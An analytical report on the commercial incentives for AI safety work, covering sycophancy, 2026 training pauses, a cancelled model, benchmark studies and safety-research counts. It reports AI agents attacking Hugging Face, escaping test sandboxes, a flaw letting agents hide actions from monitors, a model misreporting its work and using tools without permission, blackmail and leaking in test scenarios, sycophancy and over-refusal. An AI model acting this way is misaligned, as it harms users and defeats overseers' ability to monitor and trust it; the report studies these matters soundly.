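Defenders of alignment research can reply that a flattering model is a misaligned one. OpenAI's own rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the April update didn't do what its developer intended. It also didn't do what users say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. On this view, RLHF went wrong by optimising for approval in the moment instead of users' lasting interests, and the solution is better alignment research.

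This is right as far as the definition goes, and it fits the evidence that developers can reduce the problem. Naveed and Fain raised accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82% by changing only the instructions, and Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy with a penalty much like the one Shapira and colleagues analysed.

But the reply doesn't establish that the better-aligned model would sell. Users would have to notice eventually that honesty serves them better, and reward the seller for it. The three-week study showed no sign of this. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood as the weeks went by, and throughout the study they found it more helpful than the neutral group found theirs. Three weeks is short, though, and the harm from a bad decision about a marriage or a job may take years to appear, by which time the user may not connect it with the chatbot.

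Developers also have to decide what a user's lasting interests are, and a company that overrules its customers' preferences can easily become patronising. Someone who wants comfort after a bereavement isn't wrong to dislike a critique. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review of risks to mental health, argues that sycophancy is a psychosocial safety concern "rather than a technical alignment problem". Sycophancy can be both, but treating it as a technical problem suggests work on better reward signals, while treating it as a psychosocial concern suggests studying what happens to people over months of use.

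### Do business customers have the same incentive?

How much a developer gains from a flattering model depends on how it charges. Subscription income grows when customers stay longer, while advertising income also grows when they use the app more. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs $8 to serve and has a 90% chance of renewing each month, so he stays for ten months on average and brings in $12 × 10 = $120 after running costs. Suppose a more flattering model makes him chat a quarter more, which raises the monthly cost to $10, and lifts his chance of renewing to 92%, so he stays for 12.5 months. He then brings in $10 × 12.5 = $125, only $5 more. If the app also earns $4 a month from showing him advertisements, and this rises to $5 with the extra use, the total goes from $160 to $187.50.

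A company that buys a model to review contracts has a good reason to prefer one that disagrees with it, because the company pays for the mistake if the model praises a bad clause. This supports Amodei's argument that selling to businesses gives developers better incentives.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because employees who use the model at work may also like being agreed with. Anthropic says it often wins companies through employees who like Claude and recommend it. Their managers might not see any harm in the results either. In Naveed and Fain's other experiment, 198 people wrote emails, such as a noise complaint to a landlord's agent, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. All the groups improved by about the same amount, so a manager reading the emails would have had no reason to pay for the more honest version. But the emails were easy, and honest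 criticism might matter more for a legal argument or a software design.

Some businesses also sell to consumers. A company that builds a companionship app on another developer's model has the same reason as any consumer app company to want the model to flatter users, and the developer earns more when those users talk for longer.

Before signing a contract, business buyers can test whether a model gives way to users' wrong opinions. A bank could take a few hundred questions from its own work and ask the model each one twice, first plainly and then with a wrong answer presented as the employee's opinion. The increase in errors would show how much the model defers to the user. Consumers rarely run such tests, and few would want to.

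## What has caution cost AI developers?

A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering risks losing some approval from users. It can lose much more by holding back a finished model or refusing a large customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps like these in 2026, and some of the costs became public because Anthropic was about to sell shares and had to warn investors about them. There are figures for only a few of these costs, and several turned out smaller than they first looked.

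### Pauses in training

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it restart. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to a statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

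The delay was short. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4–15 million. Even $15 million is less than three hours' revenue at the $50 billion a year that OpenAI later reported to investors. But this estimate, the best available, leaves out staff time and the research that didn't happen during the pause.

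The monitoring that OpenAI introduced will cost more in the long run. Other AI models now watch its models in training and testing for signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on that computing would pay another $200 million. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably have paid for some of them anyway.

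In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses.

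OpenAI benefited from the 11-day pause. It had already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each further escape could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Earlier in the year, outside reviewers had also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness, but the reviewers hadn't checked. Much of the pause therefore looks like ordinary maintenance that OpenAI had put off. The fix to Brotli also helped companies that had paid nothing for it.

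### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at complex tasks done without human help. But it was worse at matching its actions to what the user intended, didn't always report honestly what it had done, and sometimes used outside tools without permission. OpenAI said the training pause hadn't affected this model, so the cancellation was a separate decision.

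OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a better model. OpenAI also planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, so it didn't waste the money it had spent on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

While OpenAI was waiting, its competitors moved ahead. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was cheaper per token at its launch and scored higher on Artificial Analysis's general index. On that index, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57, Gemini 4 Carbon 60 and Fable 5.2 65. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, which put OpenAI back ahead of Google but still behind Anthropic. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, only eight days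 before GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of OpenAI's customers may have switched in that time, but the company hasn't published a figure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also announced that the new Astra's input and output prices were 20% below the old one's. OpenAI may have needed to cut prices to win customers back, or the new model may have been cheaper to run.

GPT-6.1 Astra also probably would not have sold well for long. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts needs a truthful report of what the agent did, and this model didn't always provide one. A developer that cared only about revenue might have cancelled it too, especially after the embarrassment of withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update. The cancellation is better evidence that alignment failures damage a product than that OpenAI made a large sacrifice for safety.

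### Anthropic's postponed training run

Anthropic also slowed down after its own incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a bigger delay in October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of its models' weights. The weights are the model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for it. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary,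 quotes the warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

This warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought precautions could plausibly cost money, but not how much.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November. He said the delay, of at least six weeks, was meant to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is "substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

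The faster a developer is progressing, the more progress it loses with each week of delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the central estimate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year before.

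Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm that the company moved it. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, but thinks the November announcement presented a delay that investors already knew about as leadership. It also objects that Anthropic kept releasing products, launching Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so any loss of sales from the training delay would come in 2027 or later.

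Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see six weeks as a serious loss. But some of the rise came from index funds, which had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at that day's close.

Two earlier delays were longer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, so OpenAI probably launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was waiting. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

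Any loss from the Mythos delay is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts, because revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. Revenue might have grown faster with Mythos on sale. But if Anthropic was short of computing capacity, customers using Mythos would have displaced customers using other models, and the loss would have been smaller than the missed Mythos sales.

### Selling to fewer people

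A developer can release a model to selected organisations only. Anthropic first gave Mythos to around forty companies, and *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare providers. But according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

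GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability it calls Critical, so the public version refuses advanced requests such as writing a working attack on a software flaw. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* explains that OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that the next version added more filters and that OpenAI was working to expand Daybreak.

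Much of the burden falls on legitimate security firms, which sometimes need a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI loses their business or gets it only after vetting them, but it can sell the model to everyone else for writing, coding and research. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the alternative may be not selling the model at all, in which case the restriction earns money.

### The data retained with Claude Fable 5

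The clearest case of a safety measure driving customers away is the data retention rule that Anthropic announced when it launched its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Anthropic said it would keep customers' prompts and the models' replies for 30 days. Many large companies had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic kept nothing. Anthropic said the rule changed things only for these customers, including those who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

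Safety monitoring seems to have been the reason. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each conversation and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Someone might ask for one harmless-looking piece of an attack on Monday and another from a different account on Thursday. Stored records also help Anthropic notice when someone is using a customer's stolen login. Anthropic said it did not want to train its models on the data.

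Anthropic's later behaviour supports this. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that, before changing the rule, the company acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. The replacement system, released in an early version on 23 November, still requires 30 days of storage, but customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data there and alerts the customer to anything suspicious. A company that secretly wanted the data would have had little reason to give it up and keep the scanning.

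Anthropic's data retention requirement kept out valuable customers, including those expected to care most about having a careful supplier. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them because storing confidential data with Anthropic would break privacy rules.

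The lost sales are hard to estimate. The data retention rule may partly explain Fable 5's small share of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought, but Fable 5 was also expensive, and most small firms never had zero data retention in the first place. Zvi Mowshowitz gave other reasons besides data retention for Anthropic's slower third quarter.

Competition shortened the episode. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention offer in August, and that Anthropic announced a replacement for its retention policy less than a month later. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until the new system was ready. More than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks, helped design the system. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, though customers pay their cloud provider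 for storage.

The new design costs Anthropic less business but gives up some safety. Anthropic gets an alert when the software finds a problem but can't read the conversation behind it, so the customer decides what to do. This works well when a thief has stolen a bank's login, but badly when the customer is misusing the model.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also lost the US government as a customer because of limits on how Claude could be used. The government wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which marks it as a danger to national security, and barred it as a supplier.

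Nolan (2026) describes the litigation in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" however it ended. Other customers might delay buying, stay away or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company could therefore lose more than the government's own spending, since a defence contractor might avoid Claude to stay on good terms with the Pentagon. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* quotes another warning that the company's public positions on AI safety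 could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

Anthropic still grew rapidly in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the ban. Any government work it lost was small compared with that growth, but total revenue doesn't show how many cautious companies would have signed with Anthropic if not for the dispute.

Standing up to the Pentagon may also have won Anthropic sympathy and new subscribers. Total revenue is a poor measure of this because so much of its growth came from businesses. A better test would compare new personal subscriptions in the weeks before and after the refusal, in the United States and in countries where few people had heard of it.

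The case provides little evidence about the return on alignment research. A perfectly aligned model could carry out mass surveillance exactly as its user intended. Anthropic's losses resulted from its decision about whom to serve and how, which a company with no alignment researchers could also have made.

### The promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to develop or release more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. It claimed that the promise had a commercial benefit, and TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* set out the argument in May 2025. If Anthropic can't release a model without safeguards, it loses customers when the safeguards are late, so it has a financial reason to develop them early. The promise therefore gave safety research a private return.

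The incentive depended on Anthropic keeping its promise, but the policy was voluntary, Anthropic judged its own compliance, and a breach carried no penalty except damage to its reputation. Anthropic had already weakened the policy in one respect. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had originally promised to define its fourth level of safety, including tests for warning signs, before it reached the third. The company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025 without having published those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated and that the current one defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level.

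Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy, effective 24 February 2026, and dropped the promise to pause. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also justified the change, according to eido-askayo, by saying that some safeguards need action by the whole industry. If a careful developer stops while the others carry on, it loses influence and the dangerous models arrive anyway.

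The argument is reasonable, but it was as true in 2023 as in 2026. By 2026, Anthropic had much more to lose. Its annualized revenue was a little over $2 billion in May 2025 and about nine times that in the first quarter of 2026. The company accepted inevitable criticism to avoid a pause that might never have become necessary, which suggests it thought a pause would be very expensive.

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, examines who could now stop Anthropic from starting its next training run, and counts the scaling policy among the restraints already gone. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week delay without waiting for anyone. It was evidently willing to pay for a short pause on its own terms, even though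 it had refused to promise one.

### Why the public record misleads

Some of these costs bought protection against accidents. Suppose a delay costs a developer $600 million in sales and avoids a 1% chance of a serious accident. If the accident would cost the developer $100 billion, the delay saves it $1 billion on average, which is more than the lost sales. If most of that loss would fall on other people and the developer would bear only $30 billion, the delay saves it just $300 million on average. The developer then has a financial reason to go ahead, even though society as a whole would be better off if it waited.

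Developers can't easily insure against a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover one. Without full insurance, the company has a stronger reason to be careful, but only for losses up to its own value.

Developers can also have reasons to exaggerate how much they lose by being cautious. Amodei had a reason to present the November delay as a real sacrifice, because he was asking Congress to impose similar delays on his competitors. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings about AI this year kept coming around the time of product launches or fundraising, but admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

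The cases that reach the public are also an unusual sample. GPT-6.1 Astra missed its release date, the data rule angered large companies, and the Pentagon dispute ended up in court. Safeguards that cost almost nothing and annoy nobody don't make the news, so the public cases probably exaggerate the typical cost of caution. But the public rarely hears when a company overrules its safety staff to avoid a delay, and those decisions would show how expensive the company expected caution to be. The GPT-4o update is an exception. After users complained, OpenAI admitted that it had released the update despite its testers' doubts.

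## How often do safety and product value diverge?

Nobody has counted how often safety and product value diverge. A count would need to list safety techniques and give the effect of each on severe risk and on revenue. Developers keep the revenue figures private, and nobody knows how to measure an effect on disasters that haven't happened. Researchers have measured related things, such as which safety scores rise as models become more capable, how much ability models lose in safety training, and what kinds of safety research companies publish.

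### Which safety scores rise with capability?

Customers generally want more capable models, so capability is a useful, if imperfect, proxy for product value. If a safety score rises with capability, a developer that improves its product also improves the score at no extra cost, but if the score falls as capability rises, the developer has to spend money to keep it from dropping.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) sorted safety benchmarks this way in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a capability gain as safety progress. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

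The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the benchmarks so that their scores all had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's weighted total is its capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, a fairly large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

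For each safety benchmark, the team then compared the models' ranking with their ranking by capability score. They used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models finish in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third swap places. Those two models each move by one rank, so the sum of the squared rank differences is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. The correlation ranges from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones. The team scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

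| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Reading and science questions used in research on overseeing abler systems (QuALITY, GPQA) | 89%, 78% |
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 79%, 62% |
| Bias (Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs) | 33%, 29% |
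| Matching confidence to accuracy | 20% |
| Resisting three sets of jailbreaks | −28% to −43% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81% to −88% |

Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68%, so the benchmarks in the top four rows behave much like ordinary capability tests. The team counted correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

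The result for preferred answers supports the first claim in the funding argument by confirming that what people like and what researchers call alignment overlap heavily on these tests. It also weakens the claim, because a developer can raise such a score by training a larger model, without any alignment research. The WMDP result is close to true by definition, because the test counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe and a model that knows more biology also knows more of the dangerous parts.

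A small change in the scoring can turn a measure of honesty into a measure of accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, gives

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for the first model

and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. The second model looks more honest only because it knows more. Among the chat models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure that isolates calibration correlated at 20%.

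Ren and colleagues concluded from this that researchers who care about safety should leave the problems that fade as models grow and work on those that persist or get worse. They also warned that scientists applying for grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

The models in the study are now far behind the best models. Correlations across models also can't show what happens when a developer applies a safety technique to one model, and the decision to apply it is what affects a product.

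#### Newer tests of the same idea

The closest recent check, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that ranked models reliably. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

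BBQ, a test of social bias, includes an item in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report when they launch a model, so an improvement in reasoning can be mistaken for an improvement in fairness.

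Desai and colleagues also found a clear case of divergence. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that look dangerous. Customers dislike over-refusal, so models that are safer on this measure are usually more annoying to use, at least as developers currently train them.

The correlations depend partly on how the tests work. Benchmarks that use an AI model as the judge resembled each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. The study also covered only single exchanges, not agents.

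*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, comes closest to comparing safety with something a customer would pay for. The researchers gave models from 2024 and 2025 two knowledge exams and 40 simulated retail customer-service tasks, and found a correlation of 0.60 between knowledge and success at the tasks. They also put 21 models in invented situations where the model could blackmail someone or leak information. There the correlation between knowledge and good behaviour was −0.44, so models that knew more tended to behave worse.

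That second figure shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, and its margin of error includes −0.44. Earlier, a trade-off between two safety tests had looked strong among seven models (−0.64) but disappeared when the group grew to 18 (0.02). Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They ran each model once per test, and the scenarios were fictional.

If the true correlation is near zero, a customer who buys the most capable model does not, on average, get a safer or more dangerous one. But individual models differed widely. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Models from different developers also behaved differently even when their knowledge scores were similar, which suggests that developers' training choices matter. A buyer could not have learned about these differences by comparing customer-service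 results.

### What does safety training cost reasoning models?

Anthropic's early papers found that alignment training helped large models on standard tests. Reasoning models have reopened the question of whether safety and product value diverge, because developers train them heavily on maths and code, which can weaken earlier safety training.

*Safety Tax* (2025) examined the common practice of training a model to reason and then training it to be safe. The reasoning training made the model better at solving problems but less safe. The safety training made it safe again but took away some of its reasoning ability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the *Safety Tax* researchers tried two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

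*SAVeR²* (2026) measures this tax as any drop in the model's performance on reasoning tasks after safety training. If a reasoning model solves 80 problems out of 100 before safety training and 74 after, the tax is 6 points. A customer who has to redo every failure by hand would then have 26 to redo instead of 20, which is 30% more work.

As with Anthropic's early models, the size of the tax depends on the baseline. If the model solved 50 problems before its reasoning training, the safe version solves 24 more than the model the developer began with, and the developer could describe the combined result as a large gain. But at launch the developer is choosing between a version that solves 80 problems and a safe version that solves 74, and a less scrupulous competitor can sell the version that solves 80.

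*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several ways researchers have found to reduce the loss. One team used safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning, which gave a better balance between safety and ability. Another froze the parameters that matter most for reasoning so that safety training couldn't change them. A third built examples that prompt the model to use safety knowledge it already has. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model using checks that a computer can verify.

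Ordinary RLHF also makes models worse at some tasks. Lin and colleagues, whose work the 2025 survey describes, measured losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, worked best. According to the survey, the remedies reduce the losses, but a slight loss remains.

The survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes an answer to the question of how often safety and product value diverge. The definition in *SAVeR²* allows the tax to be zero, so whether a tax exists can be tested. People who propose a remedy also have some interest in finding a large tax before applying it and a small one afterwards.

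Developers of commercial models rarely publish comparable figures, though Anthropic did so for its classifiers. Because these classifiers are filters around the model, they avoid most of the damage that retraining can do to its reasoning. A developer can therefore sometimes make a model safer by using more computing instead of reducing the model's ability.

### What safety research do companies publish?

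Companies' choices of research show what they think is worth paying for. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on work that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It puts each paper into one category.

Thirty-one papers (39%) were about improving human feedback. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, had 19 papers (24%). Robustness had ten and safety evaluations had nine. Every other category had three or fewer.

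Delaney and colleagues then asked how each kind of work might help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected three areas to stay neglected:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are simple models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for example by deceiving people, to find out whether safety techniques can fix them. There was one paper. The work can alarm the public, and a company that has shown how its products might be unsafe may be easier to sue for negligence.
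- **Multi-agent safety** deals with accidents that arise when several AI systems interact. There were no papers that fitted, although DeepMind had done related work. When such an accident happens it may be unclear whose system was at fault, so each company has less reason to prevent it.
- **Safety by design** looks for new kinds of AI that come with stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs of safety. There were two papers. The work is long-term, and the first systems it produced might be less capable.

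Together these areas account for three papers of the 80, or about 4%.

Safety and usefulness conflict more directly in the case of power-seeking. An AI that manages a company's supply chain needs to make long plans and pursue a goal persistently. Researchers worry about these traits because an AI that has them may gather money or access that nobody meant it to have, but limiting those traits could make the product worse.

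Commercial incentives alone don't explain interpretability research. Few customers can see progress in it, yet it accounted for almost a quarter of the papers, most of them from Anthropic. Delaney and colleagues thought the work might help with hiring or reflect Anthropic's values and history. Companies evidently do some safety research that brings in little revenue, but a government can't count on one company's values lasting.

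The count leaves out unpublished work. Companies may keep useful results from competitors and robustness research from attackers. The large human feedback category also covers work as different as RLHF, which improves products at once, and debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments so that a person can judge questions too hard to judge alone. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on techniques that were ready to use.

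#### Later counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader count, which added Meta and Microsoft and included all research on safety and reliability, even on products already in use. Of the 2,157 papers on generative AI that the five companies published between January 2020 and March 2025, 383 (about 18%) were about safety or reliability. The share was 13% for six leading American universities. The companies focused increasingly on alignment and on testing before release. Strauss and colleagues later published the study in IEEE Access, a peer-reviewed journal.

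Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with what the team called high-stakes areas, such as persuasion, medical and financial uses, misinformation and hallucinations. The share for universities was 6%. The low company share is odd if companies research what is profitable, because hallucinations cost customers money. Companies may be working on them without publishing, since a fix is worth more if rivals don't have it. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies also have little wish to publicise harm from products they are selling. Both explanations may be true, but a count of papers can't test either. The team also used an OpenAI model to help classify papers, so borderline papers could have been classified either way.

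More recent counts are rougher. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, found that the safety share of Anthropic's publications had been falling steadily, while OpenAI's and DeepMind's had risen slightly. The fall may only mean that Anthropic's product teams, such as the one behind its coding tool, now publish more. The author considers the count accurate but doubts that it measures what matters.

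Most safety research now comes from outside these companies. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts about 2,300 safety papers, of which 107 have authors from DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about 10% of the papers.

The field as a whole has nonetheless moved towards problems that matter for products. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that research on robustness, defences, limiting dangerous abilities and modelling threats grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals and agency are, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The change followed the spread of chatbots. The 2020 shares probably come from very few papers, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its direction is clear.

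### Safety work by type

The table combines these counts with the evidence on customers from earlier sections. The ratings are judgements about products on sale in 2026.

| Type of work | Effect on product value | Main reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Large gain | Users notice it immediately | Strong for usefulness, weaker for revenue |
| Reducing hallucination | Gain, partly offset | Customers check less, but a model that admits ignorance can fall in the rankings | Moderate |
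| Prompt-injection defence | Gain for agents with access to private data | The customer is usually the victim | Moderate for protection, weak for sales |
| Misuse refusal | Small loss for most customers, large gain if the model couldn't be released without it | It mostly protects strangers and blocks some harmless requests | Moderate for the loss, weak for the gain |
| Interpretability | Small and indirect | It may help with hiring, regulation and model design | Weak |
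| Detecting deception | Gain or loss | It catches agents that misreport their work, but can delay a launch | Weak |
| Oversight of systems abler than people | Little so far | People can still judge most of what customers buy | Weak, mostly argument |

Three of the seven types mainly help the product, two can help or hurt it, and two do little either way. These counts don't measure how often safety and product value diverge, because the types differ in size and importance. Sycophancy is also hard to place in one group, since users often reward it.

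Oversight is harder to rate than the table suggests. Researchers test oversight methods on difficult question sets such as GPQA, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on these rise with capability. A method that gets more science questions right will look commercially valuable. But a higher score doesn't establish that people can catch a system more capable than they are when it deliberately gives wrong answers, which is what matters for severe risk.

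### Will today's overlap last?

There are good reasons to expect safety and product value to overlap more over time. In early work, alignment training hurt the performance of small models but improved that of larger ones, and Anthropic's filters came to need far less compute within about a year. Honesty also matters more to customers as agents take over more of their work, as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggested. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on honesty for commercial reasons, and on power-seeking too if their systems began to show it.

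This argument relies on customers or developers noticing the failures. Suppose two agents do equally good work, but one of them will steal data if it gets a safe opportunity, which happens in one task out of a million. A careful buyer tries each agent on 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing a theft is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

so 99 buyers out of 100 would find no difference and would pay the same for both. If customers together run 10 million tasks a day, the bad agent steals about ten times a day. Somebody will probably notice eventually, and the market can then punish the developer.

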